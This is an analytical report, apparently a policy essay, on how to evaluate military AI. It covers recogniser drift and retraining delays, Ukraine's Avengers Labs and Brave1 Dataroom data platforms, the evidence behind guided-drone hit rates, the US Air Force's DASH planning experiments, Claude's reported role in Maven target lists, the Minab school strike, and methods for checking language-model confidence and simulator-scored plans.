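Cutting a week from the labelling and delivery delay raises the average by 5 points, while cutting a week from the interval between retraining rounds raises it by 2.5. A military that already retrains often may therefore gain more from faster labelling and delivery than from more frequent retraining.

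The average can also hide periods when the model is too inaccurate to use. If a commander needs at least 65 percent accuracy, a model replaced every four weeks without delay is good enough for the first three weeks. With a three-week delay, each new model starts at exactly 65 percent and falls below the limit almost immediately.

Real losses are less regular. CEPA estimates that the innovation cycle at the front takes months, or sometimes weeks, but a single new kind of cage could cause a sudden drop in accuracy. Maven seems to have lost most of its accuracy as soon as it changed theatres. If the enemy responds to each new model, repeated retraining may never settle, as explained earlier. Small losses are also hard to detect. With 100 labelled images a week, a drop from 80 to 75 percent could easily be chance. The unit would need about 530 independent images in each week for a drop of that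 size just to reach statistical significance.

### How Ukraine shares its data

Ukraine has organised much of this cycle centrally. The Avengers team began in 2022 as volunteers who labelled roadside camera footage of Russian columns and trained models to recognise the vehicles. After the Russians retreated from the north, few vehicles passed those cameras, and the models lost much of their value within months. The team switched to drone footage, where vehicles appear at different angles and sizes, and wrote common labelling rules for details such as resolution and season.

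Companies can now train their own models on the ministry's data. In January 2026 Ukraine's government opened Brave1 Dataroom, which runs on software from the American company Palantir. It began with ordinary and thermal images of aerial targets, particularly Russia's Shahed attack drones, according to Ukrainska Pravda's *Ukraine launches platform for testing AI models based on frontline data* (2026). The images come from different sensors, times of day and kinds of weather. By June, more than 100 Ukrainian companies had access, according to the Ministry of Defence's *Over 100 Ukrainian companies are already leveraging Brave1 Dataroom*.

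A second platform, Avengers Labs, also covers ground targets. *Ukrainian defense companies to train their own AI models*, by Ukraine's Ministry of Defence (August 2026), describes a set of 5 million labelled frames, mostly from Delta, the military's battle-management system. The ministry used them to train a recogniser that processes more than 100,000 drone video streams a month and, according to the ministry, detects 70 percent of all enemy targets in real time. To know that share, the ministry would need a separate record of the targets the software missed, but it doesn't describe one or give a false alarm rate. The drone maker Ihor Matviyuk, quoted earlier, estimated that automatic targeting captures less than half of targets. Both figures could be right if the ministry counted only targets that people could see in the video.

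On 24 August 2026, Britain signed an agreement that gives it access to Avengers Labs. *New partnership set to see the UK and Ukraine develop battle winning* (UK Prime Minister's Office, 2026) lists the first two projects. One turns buried fibre-optic cables into sensors for guarding bases, and the other explores low-power AI chips for drones and robots. Neither is a vehicle recogniser, and three days after the signing a defence source confirmed that Britain was still only considering using Avengers Labs data to identify targets (Rozouvan, 2026, *UK considering using Ukraine's Avengers Labs data for target identification*).

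In September the British defence ministry invited up to a dozen companies to propose uses for the platform. Livingstone (2026), in *Ukraine’s deadly AI training platform for drone tech opens to UK companies*, reports that they must work inside a secure system and can't download the data. Ukraine also removes identifying details and delays the data's release to protect troops who are still fighting. The delay is reasonable, but it adds to L in the formula above. At a loss of 5 points a week, a month's delay would make a new model about 20 points less accurate on the current front. The delay matters less to a British company training a model to recognise tanks in general.

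In November, Denmark signed a letter of intent that also covers Avengers Labs (Singsit, 2026, *Ukraine, Denmark agree on defence AI cooperation, Avengers Labs access*). Later that month, the ministry announced that it would merge Avengers Labs with the Brave1 Dataroom. By then, more than 130 companies in the Dataroom had built over 1,000 models for intercepting aerial targets, according to a Ukrainian-language report in Компьютерное Обозрение, *Платформи Brave1 Dataroom та Avengers Labs об'єднають для створення AI-моделей*. The number of models shows that companies use the platform, but not how well the models work.

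### What the figures on guided drones measure

CSIS reports that in Ukraine, letting drones steer themselves at the end of a flight raised the share of attacks that hit their targets from around 10–20 percent to around 70–80 percent. At 15 percent, one hit takes nearly seven drones on average, and at 75 percent it takes 1.3. This roughly matches CSIS's statement that one or two drones can now do the work of eight or nine.

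The paper's figures come from Kateryna Bondar's interviews with dozens of officials and manufacturers. Several of them, from different military organisations and companies, agreed that the numbers were correct. This is useful evidence, but the paper includes no strike records and no trial comparing similar crews attacking similar targets with and without guidance. It also reports that highly skilled pilots hit 30 to 50 percent of the time by hand. For them, a rise to 70–80 percent would multiply hits by 1.4 to 2.7, less than the paper's headline claim of three to four times. In 2024, Ukraine bought only 10,000 drones with such AI features, out of nearly 2 million. If the best units received them first, some of the apparent gain came from the pilots' skill.

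The guidance also covers only a small part of the task. According to Breaking Defense, a person finds and confirms the target, and the drone then flies the last 100 to 1,000 metres alone. Over that distance the software mainly has to keep following the chosen object. Much of the benefit probably comes from flying on when jamming cuts the control signal and from removing pilot error. Bondar's numbers therefore support the simpler fallback mode described in the last section, but they provide little evidence about whether a model trained on combat data can find and identify a camouflaged tank.

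### Does combat data solve the problem?

CEPA's Elena Davlikanova argues that Ukraine offers experience that "no laboratory, simulation, or peacetime exercise can replicate". Her case is strong where the same weapons appear in another war. Ukraine has sent more than 200 service personnel to the Middle East to help defend against Iran's air attacks on its neighbours. Thousands of images of Iranian-designed Shahed drones should help there, even if the sky and the landscape look different. Real footage also contains damage, dirt and improvised armour that the builder of a simulation might not think of.

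But Ukrainian data don't always transfer even within Ukraine. The models trained on roadside cameras lost their use there. Bondar told Breaking Defense that developers often tailor their data sets to one sector of the front and one type of drone. A reconnaissance drone films a vehicle from higher up and farther away than an attack drone does, so its images may not suit a model for attack drones. The type of camera also matters.

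Using Ukrainian footage to train a system for any other war means predicting that the next war will resemble this one. Hale (2026), in *'Half a million hours of Ukraine conflict drone footage' to be used*, describes a plan by the company Enabled Intelligence to train drone software on 500,000 hours of this footage, or 54 billion frames at 30 frames a second. But a land war against Russia provides no examples of Chinese destroyers, and more footage of it would not add any.

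The United States has been preparing for that case separately. In 2023 it began a large effort to collect images of Chinese vessels and train recognisers on them, partly by adapting Maven's algorithms. In 2025 the team showed General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, that a model could recognise a Chinese destroyer. Manson said in a podcast interview that it could do so "sometimes". She told The Wire China that accuracy is still lower than anyone would want, despite an enormous amount of data.

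Some drone boats have a single camera, and one drop of spray on the lens can interrupt tracking. A second lens might fix that, but more pictures of destroyers would not. The pictures also come from peacetime. In a war, crews could repaint a ship, cover parts of its outline or sail beside merchant vessels, and the pictures can't show which of these they would choose.

People involved told Manson that lower accuracy may be acceptable at sea. Once civilian ships have had time to leave an area, they argue, almost everything still there is hostile, so a recogniser only needs to detect that a vessel is present. This argument depends on another forecast, of what share of the remaining ships will be hostile. If 95 of 100 vessels are hostile, treating them all as hostile is wrong 5 percent of the time. If merchant ships can't leave and only half the vessels are hostile, the same rule is wrong 50 percent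 of the time, and the recogniser's output looks the same in both cases. Patriot's rules failed in 2003 partly because of a similar assumption about what would be in the sky.

A navy can measure how long retraining takes before a war starts, even though it can't yet collect images of that war. During an exercise, it could send out a ship with an altered outline, without telling the team that maintains the recogniser, and count the days from the first image to an updated model running on every boat. If that takes six weeks and accuracy falls by 5 percentage points a week, a model that was 80 percent accurate on the images it learned from will be 50 percent accurate on the day it is installed.

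## Judging language models used for planning and targeting

Large language models are attractive because they can learn about a change from a written briefing, whereas retraining a recogniser takes days at best. A developer trains a language model on a vast amount of text, often with images, to predict the next word or part of a word, and then trains it further to follow instructions. If an officer writes that enemy destroyers now carry a false funnel, the model can use that fact in its next answer. Militaries have begun using such models to rank targets and draft plans. The builder of a recogniser knows which images it was trained on, but a military that buys a language model usually doesn't know what text the developer used, so it can't tell which inputs are out of distribution.

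### When the user can't see the training data

Several methods from earlier sections need access to the training data. Without it, a buyer can't hold out a condition from data the developer has already trained on, or measure how far a new briefing lies from the nearest training example. A test based on a famous battle proves little, because the outcome may be in the training data. Most military briefings also use common words about aircraft, fuel and weather, so the only new thing may be one number or an unusual combination.

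The model's own probabilities don't settle the matter either. It gives a text of n words the probability

p(w₁, …, wₙ) = Π_t p(w_t ∣ w₁, …, w_{t−1})

The probability a language model assigns to its output measures how likely the wording is. If a sound plan can be worded in ten equally likely ways, the model can give each wording at most a tenth of the probability. It may also give a familiar false statement a higher probability than a surprising true one.

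A buyer can measure a model's competence task by task, using private problems written after the developer finished training. Testers can also change one fact at a time. If they halve a missile's range in the briefing and the plan still relies on the old range, the model is probably using what it learned about the missile in training.

The main argument for a general model is its breadth. A recogniser trained on ten vehicle types cannot identify an eleventh, but a model trained on text about satellites, ships and jamming may suggest something that a specialist would overlook. Staff Sergeant Jacob Mucheberger, who took part in an Air Force planning experiment, said he would automatically think of a reconnaissance aircraft when a satellite might do the job without risking a crew. DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame* (2025) also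 quotes him as saying he lacked the training to make full use of other services' systems.

Brenner (2026), in *Myth of the AI Oracle*, gives the opposing case. In 1962, after 38 days without U-2 flights over Cuba, CIA analysts wrongly concluded that the Soviet Union had placed no offensive missiles there, because it had never done anything similar. Brenner, a former head of US counterintelligence policy, expects a system trained only on the past to err in the same way. But the analysts were human, so the example shows a weakness that people and models share. He also cites senior American officers who refused in 1941 to war-game an attack on Pearl Harbor because they thought it too improbable. A language model can list such attacks in seconds, although officers can still ignore the list. A model's breadth probably helps more with thinking of possibilities than with judging how likely each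 one is.

Language models' breadth may also make them less skilled at specific tasks. In a German project that simulated fights between fleets of uncrewed vessels, language models' tactics usually lost to those of specialised AI agents, according to Defense.info's *Integration Over Numbers* (2026). If the specialised agents had trained in the same simulator, they had an advantage that would shrink in a real sea battle.

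### Plans in eight seconds

The US Air Force has tested planning software in a series of experiments called DASH, short for Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming. In the second round, held in July 2025, six companies and one Air Force team had two weeks to write software for one task, ranking the weapon systems available for destroying an identified target. A full answer could involve two aircraft with different weapons, a third to gather intelligence, and a data link between them.

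Major General Robert Claude said that staff needed about 16 minutes to produce three plans and the software about eight seconds to produce ten. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) converted this into plans per minute, which gives the often-repeated figure of 400 times faster. A commander who needs only one batch of plans gets it in 1/120 of the time. However, Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the team behind the experiments, told DefenseScoop that recommendations came 16 times faster and that there were 30 times as many.

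Some of the plans would not have worked. In The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, the general gives the example of a weapon with an infrared sensor chosen for a cloudy day. The weapon and the target both existed, but the software had left out the weather. This error differs from a hallucination, which is an invented statement presented as fact. A tired officer would take longer to notice such an omission than an imaginary aircraft.

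The Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025) reports, however, that the software was about as accurate as the staff. It adds that one change to one tool would have raised its share of valid recommendations from 70 percent to more than 90 percent. A single fault therefore caused at least two thirds of that tool's invalid recommendations. Such a fault is quick to repair once someone finds it, but until then, generating extra plans offers little protection because many of them contain the same mistake. Two of the companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem, which is too many for any staff to check.

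Later rounds have produced one striking result and few error counts:

| Round | Task | Published result on errors |
|---|---|---|
| DASH-2, July 2025 | Match weapons to a target | About the same error rate as staff |
| DASH-3, September 2025 | Draft plans involving several services | Best tool 97% viable, staff 48% |
| MASH, May 2026 | Identify objects, match weapons and draft plans in sequence | None |
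| DASH, July 2026 | Plan with a joint Air Force and Space Force crew | None |

The third round supports the argument for breadth, because the problems were unfamiliar to both sides. One was to protect a disabled Navy vessel that was drifting. People and software received the same briefing of about 20 pages. In *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* (2026), Ohlund told Breaking Defense that the people often forgot parts of it under pressure. But the organisers had deliberately taken the people outside their normal training, and the company behind the winning tool had cleaned up every spreadsheet and rewritten the narratives so that its software could read them. The 97 percent is the best of several scores, and the number of plans it is based on is not given. If there were 100, the true rate could be from about 91 to 99 percent.

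The briefing included each weapon's chance of defeating a given target. In a real war those numbers would be forecasts, so the experiment shows that software can plan well in a new situation when someone supplies the right facts. The experiment also left the earlier error largely untested. Henley explains in *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, an official account, that the simulation could not fully include weather, so people announced effects such as closed airfields themselves.

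MASH linked three tools so that one tool's output became the next one's input. Ohlund said in DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* (2026) that analysis was continuing and that early trends showed faster decisions. The error rate matters even more when tools are chained. If each of three tools is right 90 percent of the time, their errors are independent, and any error ruins the plan, only 73 percent of plans would be sound.

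None of these accounts identifies which tools used language models, though Ohlund warned about models unfamiliar with military jargon. The 2025 tools were quick prototypes, so their error rates are a poor guide to what current models can do. The missing weather is more relevant to later models, because a better model can still omit a fact that nobody gave it.

### Claude and the target lists for Iran

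By early 2026, American forces were using a language model in a war. Maven, the image-recognition project described earlier, had grown into a platform built by Palantir that combines satellite images, drone video, radar data and intercepted signals. Air Force Times reports that the language model, Claude, ran inside Maven, ranked targets by importance and drafted a legal justification for each strike. Accounts differ on how much of the work it did. Kane and Chaudhry credit it with the roughly 1,000 first-day targets mentioned earlier, while Air Force Times says the software generated hundreds of coordinates and that American forces hit more than 1,000 targets.

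A thousand targets a day is one every 86 seconds. If checking each one properly takes half an hour, a day's list takes 500 hours, or about 63 eight-hour shifts. The campaign reached 13,000 strikes in 38 days, so an error rate of one in 1,000 could mean 13 wrong targets. Testers would need about 3,000 independent cases without a mistake, drawn from conditions like those of the war, to show with 95 percent confidence that the error rate is no higher than one in 1,000.

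An Anthropic official told Defense One, for *The real danger of military AI isn't killer robots*, that the chief worry was that nobody at the company had validated its model for compiling target lists. The company also couldn't see how the military used its tools, and learned only afterwards that they had helped plan the January raid into Venezuela. The official was speaking during a dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon. Without validation, Anthropic could not vouch for the model in this use, though the model may still have been reliable. The military may have run its own classified tests, but a former senior military official told Defense One that the companies can't give units the support they need to understand the conditions in which the tools are used.

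The Pentagon worried that troops might come to depend on a single tool that a rogue developer could tamper with. It declared Anthropic's products a supply-chain risk and began replacing them. On 1 May it increased the number of companies cleared to supply advanced models to its most secret networks from one to eight. Having more suppliers reduces dependence on any one of them, but each model and each new version needs its own validation. Kane and Chaudhry note that the Pentagon has not expanded its evaluation capacity to match.

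### The strike on the school at Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, a strike hit Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. UN and Iranian officials cited by Air Force Times said it killed at least 168 people, over 100 of them under the age of 12. Other reports give slightly different totals. The school was less than 100 yards from a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard and had once been inside the base's perimeter. According to Amnesty International's analysis of satellite images, a wall separating the two went up sometime between 2013 and 2016. Reuters found that the school had its own website.

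People briefed on preliminary findings told CNN that Central Command had created the coordinates from outdated Defense Intelligence Agency data. Former military officials then told Semafor that humans, not AI, were to blame. The formal inquiry moved slowly, and in July lawmakers demanded its findings, as Stewart and Ali (2026) reported in *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*. CNN reported that month that commanders had still not ordered the usual review of the intelligence, in a story carried by Egypt Independent as *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* (2026).

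In September, officials involved in an unreleased Pentagon review gave reporters a fuller account, summarised in 凤凰网's *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026). Commercial satellite images from 2018 already showed brightly coloured walls and a football pitch. American analysts noticed the change in 2019, but recorded it in a system that was not connected to the main military intelligence database. Some Central Command staff relied too heavily on Maven and expected it to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence. Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for finding flaws in it. At that point the United States had not publicly accepted responsibility for the strike.

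*Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), a partisan newsletter, attributes these findings to Bloomberg. Its headline mentions only AI, but its text lists outdated intelligence and staff cuts as well as reliance on AI. None of these accounts establishes that Claude, or any recogniser, chose the school. On the evidence so far, people supplied and kept the outdated record, and some of their colleagues assumed that software would catch the error. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) argues that criticisms of one kind of military AI often don't apply to another. That distinction matters here because "the AI failed" could refer to a recogniser, a language model or a database, and the reported fault was in the database.

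A detector for unfamiliar inputs would probably have missed it, because the record would have contained coordinates inside a known base and a military label, like the records of buildings that really were military. In the terms used earlier, this is a change of meaning, since the input x stayed the same while the right answer y went from "military" to "school". Asking a language model the same question 100 times wouldn't have helped either, because the model would have read the same record each time.

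A much simpler check, of the record's age, could have raised doubts. If 2 percent of military buildings change use every year, a ten-year-old record has about an 18 percent chance of being wrong (1 − 0.98¹⁰). Software can calculate a record's age and block any target without a recent image. A language model's breadth could also have helped, since one with access to other sources might have found the school's website. But someone would have had to assign it that search, and Palantir's reply suggests that nobody had agreed whose job it was.

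### Asking the model, and asking it again

The easiest way to check a language model's answer is to prompt it to state its confidence as a number. The model generates this number as text, just as it generates the answer, so engineers have to test whether it matches how often the model is right. OpenAI did this in 2024 with SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. Answers with higher stated confidence were more often correct, but the stated confidence was consistently too high. A unit could use such numbers to decide which answers to check first, but not as the probability that an answer is correct.

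Another method is to ask the same question several times and measure agreement. Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues published a version of it in *Nature* in 2024:

1. Generate several answers to one question, with some randomness in the choice of words.
2. Group the answers that mean the same thing.
3. Calculate the entropy of the groups' shares, using the formula given earlier for disagreement among models.

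The entropy is 0.88 bits if seven answers in ten give a missile's range as 50 kilometres and three give 80, and zero if all ten agree. Averaged over 30 combinations of model and question set, the method separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 79 percent, about ten points better than the alternatives. It can't detect an error that the model makes every time, such as leaving out the weather.

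Disagreement among a language model's plans is weak evidence of error, because two different routes to a target can both be good. It makes more sense to ask the model repeatedly about the facts a plan depends on, such as fuel, range and timing, and to compare those answers, since two different ranges for one missile can't both be right.

When an input is unfamiliar, a model's most important behaviour is refusing to answer. Kane and Chaudhry cite HalluLens, a 2025 benchmark on which leading models hallucinated on roughly 27 to 85 percent of short factual questions. When asked about things that did not exist, the models invented an answer up to 94 percent of the time. A military could write its own version of this second test in an afternoon, for example by asking for the range of a missile that nobody has built. These figures come from models several generations old that answered from memory,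 so a planning tool that works from supplied documents should do better.

Developers can train models to refuse more often. OpenAI's *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) argues that standard tests encourage guessing, because "I don't know" scores no better than a wrong answer. It compares two of the company's models on SimpleQA:

| Model | Declined | Right | Wrong | Right when it answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
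| o4-mini | 1% | 24% | 75% | 24% |
| GPT-5-thinking-mini | 52% | 22% | 26% | 46% |

The newer model got slightly fewer questions right but made about a third as many errors. Even so, it was wrong more than half the time when it did answer.

All of these results concern factual questions with known answers, so they are weak evidence about an unfamiliar planning task. The published DASH accounts give no figures on whether a tool's confidence predicted which of its plans would fail. Pfaff (2026) explains in *Fighting with Data*, a US Army War College monograph, why such figures are hard to produce. If a recogniser reports a tank, a person can check the report against the sensor data, but nobody can know in advance whether a plan will work. Even the outcome may not show whether it was a good plan, since a failed plan may have been the best one available.

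That leaves staff to judge the output. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI*, Major General Luke Cropsey, who ran the Air Force's battle-management programmes, recommends starting with narrow uses, where experienced people have a good sense of what the answer should look like. This is sensible, but it gives up much of the benefit of a general model, which is most useful on problems that staff don't know well. Those are also the problems on which they are least able to spot a subtle error. In DASH-3, fewer than half of the staff's own plans were viable.

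People may also stop checking a model's answers. Defense One describes a Wharton study from January 2026 in which users spent less and less time checking the answers and relied on them even when they knew the answers were wrong. In a Princeton paper from February, a popular chatbot's default behaviour made users more confident without bringing them closer to the truth. A reviewer can write down a mission's main risks before reading the model's plan, then see whether the plan deals with them. For example, an officer who had listed cloud as a risk would have caught the plan's use of an infrared weapon.

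### When a simulator marks the plan

A combat simulator can test thousands of plans without tiring. It runs a plan a against many enemy responses e and averages the results:

V(a) = E over e∼F of S(a, e)

S is 1 if the plan succeeds and 0 if it fails, and F is the simulator builders' forecast of what the enemy will do. More simulator runs make the average of S more precise, but they can't correct F. In the example below, the builders expect the enemy to defend a port 90 percent of the time and an airfield otherwise. The real enemy defends the port 30 percent of the time.

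| | If the enemy defends the port | If it defends the airfield | Score in the simulator | Success in the war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A | 90% | 20% | 83% | 41% |
| Plan B | 70% | 60% | 69% | 63% |

After 10,000 runs, Plan A's score of 83 percent has a random error of less than one percentage point, but it is 42 points too high. Plan A is better only if the enemy defends the port more than two thirds of the time. If the planner reports that threshold instead of only the score, the commander can debate with intelligence staff whether the enemy would defend the port that often.

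Choosing among many plans makes the scores more misleading. Suppose the 300 plans for one problem are equally good, and the simulator's errors vary from plan to plan with a standard deviation of five points. The plan with the top score will look about 14 points better than it is. A language model that trains on the simulator's scores will learn to produce plans that the simulator overrates, because they earn the highest reward.

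War games have the same weakness if one side models both forces. The Air Force wants AI agents to represent every unit in its games and plans to use the same tools for friendly and enemy forces. Eliahu Niewood, who directs the department's studies and analysis, said in November 2026 that nobody really knows how to include the fog of war, even for the American side. He also warned that "adversaries may think differently than we do" (Losey, 2026, *How AI Will Change the Way the Air Force Does Wargames*). He hopes that using models to simulate individual commanders will help. But China has not fought a major regional war recently, so its simulated commanders would be based on doctrine, exercises and the model's training data. If one model plays both sides, it may also develop blind spots like those of the Go programs that trained against themselves.

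Henley reports in *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* that the most recent DASH scenarios came from the experiment centre's own veteran operators, who have more than 50 years of combined experience. The scenarios included changes to the rules of engagement during the game, which is a good way to test whether software responds to changed instructions. The same method could test assumptions about the enemy. The organisers already let people announce bad weather by hand, so a separate team could announce, halfway through, that enemy missiles fly 20 percent farther than the briefing said. The evaluators would then count how many tools change their plans to keep aircraft out of range.
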